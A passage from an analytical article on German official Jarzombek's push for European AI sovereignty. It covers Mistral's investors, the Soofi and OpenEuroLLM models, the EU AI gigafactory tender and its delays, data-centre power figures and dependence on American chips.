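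Mistral's most important investor is also European. In September 2025 ASML became its largest shareholder by putting 1.3 billion euros into a 1.7 billion euro funding round, which valued Mistral at 11.7 billion euros. Jarzombek praised ASML in committee two months later without mentioning this investment. ASML is a good example of what he asks of industry, and it went further by investing in Mistral as well as buying from it. Mistral raised money again in September 2026.

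Even so, Fortune in 2024 counted Mistral among the model developers that had formed close partnerships with the American tech giants and relied on them for cash. One partner, Microsoft, offers Mistral's models on Azure. A German company could therefore use a Mistral model there and improve Jarzombek's market-share figure, while Microsoft still controlled the data centre.

Mistral has also not caught up with the leaders. As of December 2026, the strongest public models are American and the best open-weight models are Chinese. The Chinese lead is more awkward for Mistral because the company made its name with open models.

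Researchers who commented on the German government's new cooperation with the chipmaker Nvidia in October 2026 agreed that Europe is behind both countries. They saw its best chance of catching up in specific applications (Glauner, Ommer and colleagues, 2026, *Kooperation der Bundesregierung mit Nvidia und europäische KI-Souveränität*). The European Commission now also puts industrial use ahead of developing its own top models, Ströbele Romero reported. Aleph Alpha made the same choice in 2024.

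Jarzombek thinks specialised products could well raise the European share of the market, but would not give Europe the influence he expects from powerful models.

### Models with public money

Public projects are the other way to get a European model. In a parliamentary question, members of the Bundestag said that OpenEuroLLM, the European Commission's project, receives 20.65 million euros from the EU, and asked whether that was enough for a competitive large model. According to a Bundestag paper, the German government replied that costs vary with the model and its purpose, and that it had no information on the project's details. For comparison, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2024 that the models then in training cost about a billion dollars. OpenEuroLLM can also use public supercomputers, so its resources exceed the grant, but not by enough to close such a gap.

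Germany's own project is Soofi, which is meant to produce an open model of about 100 billion parameters. The AI industry association whose LEAM computing centre failed for lack of money now leads the project's consortium of research institutes and start-ups. T-Systems, Telekom's IT subsidiary and a partner in the project, announced a first model, Soofi S, for summer 2026. It was to have around 30 billion parameters and a "mixture of experts" design, which uses only part of the model for each request and so costs less to run. Larger models are to follow.

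Neither project has put Europe among the leaders, and models of this size were never likely to. The models could still be useful to authorities and companies that want to know what is in a model and adapt it themselves. Waiting for the Jülich supercomputer delayed OpenGPT-X, but Soofi avoids this by training on Telekom's AI cloud in Munich. A publicly funded project is therefore giving a German data-centre operator the kind of order Jarzombek has been asking for.

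## Who does he think should build and pay for Europe's AI data centres?

Jarzombek wants private companies to build most of Europe's AI data centres and to earn the money back from industrial customers. In the WDR interview of September 2026, he called data centres in Europe important for sovereignty and criticised big companies for investing too little. The Ostfriesen-Zeitung reported him as saying that the EU's AI gigafactories would not be enough, because anything the state does is "of course also complicated and also slow". He said industry should place orders now so that "Telekom, Schwarz and others" build what Germany and Europe need. The German state is still the largest shareholder in Deutsche Telekom. The Schwarz Group, which is also putting money into the Cohere merger, is family-owned.

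Ten months earlier he had sounded more hopeful about the gigafactories. When his colleague Thomas Pauls asked in the digital committee about joint Franco-German projects for chips or data centres, Jarzombek mentioned the gigafactories first. He recalled that five sites were planned with 100,000 GPUs each and that Germany had submitted twelve applications, and he had heard of about as many from France. He took this as a sign of strong interest and healthy competition. According to the Bundestag transcript, he added that Wildberger had already held talks to see whether some of the consortia could work together, to keep the initiative from becoming fragmented.

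The twelve applications were non-binding expressions of interest, and a binding procedure was to follow, as the Bundesregierung explained in *Zum möglichen Aufbau einer KI-Gigafabrik in Deutschland* (2025). In the same reply, from August 2025, the government said it had not tried to steer companies' decisions to take part and that doing so would be inappropriate, since a gigafactory is essentially a commercial venture. Three months later, however, its digital minister was looking for consortia that might merge.

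Jarzombek said in September 2026 that the gigafactories would not be enough, though he did not drop them. Between 2025 and 2026, his concern shifted from too many bidders to too few customers.

### How the gigafactories are meant to work

The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, through which the EU and participating countries buy supercomputers, opened the tender on 30 July 2026 for consortia to build and run up to seven gigafactories. Companies lead the consortia, but public bodies and investors can join, and a gigafactory can be spread over several countries. For example, the network supplier Nokia, the telecoms company Telia and three smaller firms plan to bid with linked sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden, according to Stan (2026), in *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*.

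The Commission expects each gigafactory to cost at least four to five billion euros, which the consortium has to raise in advance. The EU and the member states promise to buy computing time once the machines are running, but they do not pay for construction. According to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026), a critical commentary from a think tank that favours public digital infrastructure, the EU's purchases may not exceed 17 per cent of the cost of the computing equipment, and the participating states must at least match them. If the EU buys the maximum and the states only match it, their purchases would cover about a third of the equipment cost and a smaller share of the whole project, which also includes the buildings.

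In return, the public buyers receive a share of the computing capacity over five years, according to guidance that EuroHPC JU issued before the tender. The operator sells the rest to companies, start-ups and researchers. The tender documents call the public buyers a "strategic anchor customer". Jarzombek finds the state project complicated, but it relies on the use of anchor customers, which he has promoted for years.

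The tender has two parts, according to *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity*, a reprinted Commission announcement. Up to four medium-sized projects can each receive 100 million euros from the EU in a first phase and 400 million in a second. Up to three large projects can each receive 200 million and then 800 million. If all seven went ahead, the EU would pay one billion euros in the first phase and four billion in the second. Matching national money would double that five billion to ten billion, and the Commission hopes private investors will add at least 20 billion, which gives its headline figure of 30 billion.

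Only the first billion of the EU's five billion is secure. The rest depends on the EU budget from 2028, which the member states have yet to agree on, as Open Future noted in *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). Medium-sized sites are to have at least 75,000 AI processors and large ones at least 100,000, but these appear to be the targets for the second phase. The Commission's multiples imply that a large site would start with up to 50,000. Jarzombek's figure of 100,000 GPUs per site therefore fits three of the seven projects, and only if the later money arrives.

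### Where the tender stands

In August 2025 the German government expected a decision by mid-2026, but the tender did not open until the end of July, with a deadline of 12 November. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reports that in October the Commission extended the deadline to 3 December after receiving no bids. The lack of bids proves little on its own, since companies often submit bids of this size at the last moment.

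On 5 November EuroHPC again moved the deadline for the medium-sized sites, to 4 February 2027. According to *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), the extension was meant to give all member states time to complete their budget procedures and commit their money. The deadline for the large sites stayed at 3 December and has now passed.

EuroHPC planned to choose the winners in early 2027 and expected them to start operating within 18 months, according to its press release *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). Early 2027 now looks tight for the medium-sized sites. Even the large ones will probably not run before the second half of 2028, so Jarzombek is right that the scheme is slow. The latest delay, however, came from national governments, which EuroHPC did not name, that had not yet approved their share.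 Germany is one of the 18 countries that signed the joint purchasing agreement, and its coalition parties have promised to bring it at least one gigafactory.

Jarzombek had described the underlying disagreement in committee in 2025. He said France tends towards industrial policy and Germany towards a more market-liberal approach, and that each has allies in Europe. He did not think this was bad and saw the skill in using both. He was speaking about the digital summit in general, but the gigafactory scheme also combines the two approaches. Public authorities select the projects and guarantee part of the income, while companies own the sites and carry most of the risk. His remarks in September lean towards the German approach, because he would let customers decide how much gets built.

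### Munich, Rostock and Memphis

Telekom opened an AI data centre in Munich's Tucherpark in February 2026. The first stage cost around a billion euros, and the company had announced up to 10,000 GPUs for it. In November Telekom said it would spend almost 250 million euros more, double the number of high-performance chips and raise the site's power to 20 megawatts, according to Bernhard in *Ausverkauft*. The Schwarz Group plans a much bigger site near Rostock, which is to cost 5.6 billion euros and reach 240 megawatts by 2033.

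The EU gives the size of gigafactories in processors, which can be roughly converted into power demand. An Nvidia DGX B200, a server of the generation Telekom installed first, has eight GPUs and draws up to 14.3 kilowatts, or about 1.8 kilowatts per GPU. At that rate, 100,000 GPUs need around 180 megawatts.

The largest AI data centre in operation is Colossus 2, which Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee. The research group Epoch AI estimated its power at 946 megawatts in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (September 2026).

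| Site | Power | What the figure measures | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telekom, Munich | 20 MW | the installation after its expansion | first stage running |
| One large gigafactory | about 180 MW | servers only, calculated from 100,000 GPUs | in the tender stage |
| Schwarz Group, near Rostock | 240 MW | planned capacity in 2033 | announced |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | 946 MW | estimated power for computing equipment | running |

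These megawatt figures are not strictly comparable. Epoch AI's number leaves out cooling, while companies' published figures may include it or refer to grid connection capacity. Newer chips also do more work with the same electricity. Cooling might change a figure by a third, but Colossus 2 has 47 times the power of the enlarged Munich site.

The EU's whole programme of seven gigafactories would have at least 600,000 processors. With today's servers, they would draw a little over 1,000 megawatts, roughly as much as one American site that is already running. In 2023, Jarzombek's parliamentary group thought even one new site was hardly possible in a realistic time. He has become much more ambitious since then, while the gap with the United States has widened.

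### Would more orders get them built?

LKZ's *Telekom verdoppelt KI-Rechenleistung in München* (2026) also reported that the Munich site was full shortly after it opened. Its customers include Siemens and Daimler Truck, so some of the large companies Jarzombek has in mind are already ordering computing power. Ferri Abolhassan, head of Telekom's subsidiary T-Systems, said he could easily fill another six or seven floors.

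Abolhassan's explanation of what holds up further building was close to Jarzombek's. He said money, land and even electricity were available, but everyone who offered them asked whether Telekom could keep the machines busy and earn back the cost. Finding enough customers took sales work, and smaller companies needed advice before they could turn a general AI model into an industrial application. Customers mainly wanted the Blackwell chips, and a second class of cards was harder to sell.

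This supports Jarzombek's view of how building gets started, since Telekom found customers and then expanded, but it does not show that German industry would fill a gigafactory with nine times as much power. Abolhassan also has good reason to describe computing time as scarce, because he sells it.

Telekom's chief executive, Tim Höttges, was much less confident about the gigafactory at the same press conference and said the company was "somewhat disappointed" by the European tender. He said the original plan had been for 30 to 35 per cent utilisation, but this referred only to the computing part, so operators could reach 10 to 15 per cent at most. He probably meant the use that public purchases would guarantee, since two shares of 17 per cent come to 34. He said operators would also have to reserve 60 per cent of their capacity for the public sector and bear high costs for idle machines,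 and that Telekom's investors could not currently finance that.

The 60 per cent figure is Höttges's. EuroHPC's guidance mentions a percentage of capacity but doesn't specify it. If he is right, appealing to industry would not solve the problem, because an operator cannot sell Siemens the machines it has to keep free for public authorities. The authorities would have to pay for more of what they reserve or reserve less. Höttges was also bargaining, as Telekom had not yet decided to invest. He said that Germany urgently needed a gigafactory but Telekom did not. The company wanted one if it could make money with it, preferably in Bavaria.

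Jarzombek is right that operators wait for customers, but in the case of the gigafactories, Telekom thinks the state is falling short as a customer.

### Electricity, land and permits

The usual other explanation is high electricity prices and slow procedures, and Jarzombek gave these more weight in November 2025. He told the committee that a national data-centre strategy was in its final stage. It was meant to make grid connections easier and reduce electricity costs and regulatory requirements, including those on waste heat. He did not mention this strategy in the reported parts of the September interview.

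The cabinet has since adopted it, and his minister presented it to parliament on 16 April 2026. Germany has more than 2,000 data centres with about three gigawatts of power in total, as Wildberger said in *Rede des Bundesministers für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung, Dr. Karsten Wildberger, zur Rechenzentrumsstrategie* (2026). They use four per cent of the country's electricity. The government wants to at least double their capacity by 2030 and quadruple the computing power for AI. The strategy has 28 measures, and Wildberger singled out three obstacles:

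- Grid connections. Companies that have no real intention of building clog the queue with speculative applications. The government wants to put these aside so that serious builders get connected sooner.
- Waste heat. Under the energy efficiency law as parliament passed it in 2023, data centres opening from July 2026 have to reuse at least a tenth of their energy, and later ones up to a fifth. This is hard to do where nobody lives nearby to be heated, so the government wants more flexible rules.
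- Business tax. Germany generally divides this tax among a company's locations according to wages. A data centre employs few people, so its town gets little money for putting up with it. Wildberger wants such towns to receive a share.

These were aims when Wildberger announced them, because a cabinet strategy cannot change the waste-heat and tax rules without legislation from parliament.

Because chips are so expensive, the price of electricity matters less to an AI data centre than keeping its machines busy. A site drawing 180 megawatts all year uses about 1.6 billion kilowatt-hours, so paying five cents more per kilowatt-hour would add about 80 million euros a year. If the site cost four billion euros and the owner wrote this off over five years, the period EuroHPC considers typical for computing equipment, the annual cost would be 800 million euros, and leaving half the machines idle would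 waste 400 million of it. The calculation is crude, since buildings last longer than five years, but it helps explain why Telekom talks about utilisation first.

Höttges said that site and electricity were not the limiting factors. But he can speak only for Telekom, which already has a site and a grid connection in Munich. For a company in the queue that Wildberger described, orders are no help until the grid operator connects it.

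Google and Microsoft can pay for data centres out of profits from their other businesses and look for users later. A European operator that depends on outside investors has to show them customers before it can raise the money. Jarzombek's appeal is therefore most useful if it produces long contracts that a bank will lend against. But he relies on persuasion here too, and a firm that can rent computing time from an American cloud service by the hour has little reason to sign a five-year contract.

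### American chips, Dutch machines

The customers most willing to sign long contracts are often American. Data-centre operators in Europe frequently lease new capacity to Amazon, Microsoft and Google because this earns back their investment faster, according to a Commission assessment that Open Future cites. The gigafactory tender allows such companies to be anchor customers, and the services they run there need not meet all of its sovereignty conditions. Bidders that depend on a few large customers must explain how they will find more European ones over time. A European gigafactory could still, at least in its first years, cover its costs by renting capacity to the American companies it is meant to make Europe less dependent on.

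The data centres also rely on American chips. Telekom's expansion in Munich adds Nvidia's B300 chips to its B200s, so the money from the orders Jarzombek wants would largely pass through Telekom to Nvidia. The gigafactories will use American processors too, as Stan noted in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid* (2026). Their operators may buy hardware from Europe or from like-minded countries. To secure supplies, the Commission has signed letters of intent with the American manufacturers Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm. The German government conceded in its reply of August 2025 that complete independence from suppliers outside the EU is probably not a sensible goal.

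It still saw a benefit, because customers who want more security than the usual providers offer would have an alternative. This seems fair, since a German operator can keep its customers' data under European law, and its installed chips would keep working if Washington stopped exports. But it could not then add or replace chips, and AI chips age quickly.

Jarzombek comes closest to answering the objection when he praises ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, in the same reply in which he described the gigafactories. Nobody had raised Nvidia, and he mentioned ASML mainly to show that one can think about these matters only in European terms. The example still has some force against the objection, because TSMC makes Nvidia's best chips in Taiwan with ASML's machines, so the United States depends on Europe as well.

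But Washington can stop a shipment of chips to Munich within days, while a halt in ASML's deliveries would take longer to have an effect. TSMC could keep printing chips for some time on the machines it already has, and any shortage that followed would hit Telekom as well as the Americans. ASML's most advanced machines also contain light sources made in San Diego, which gives Washington a say over where the machines go.
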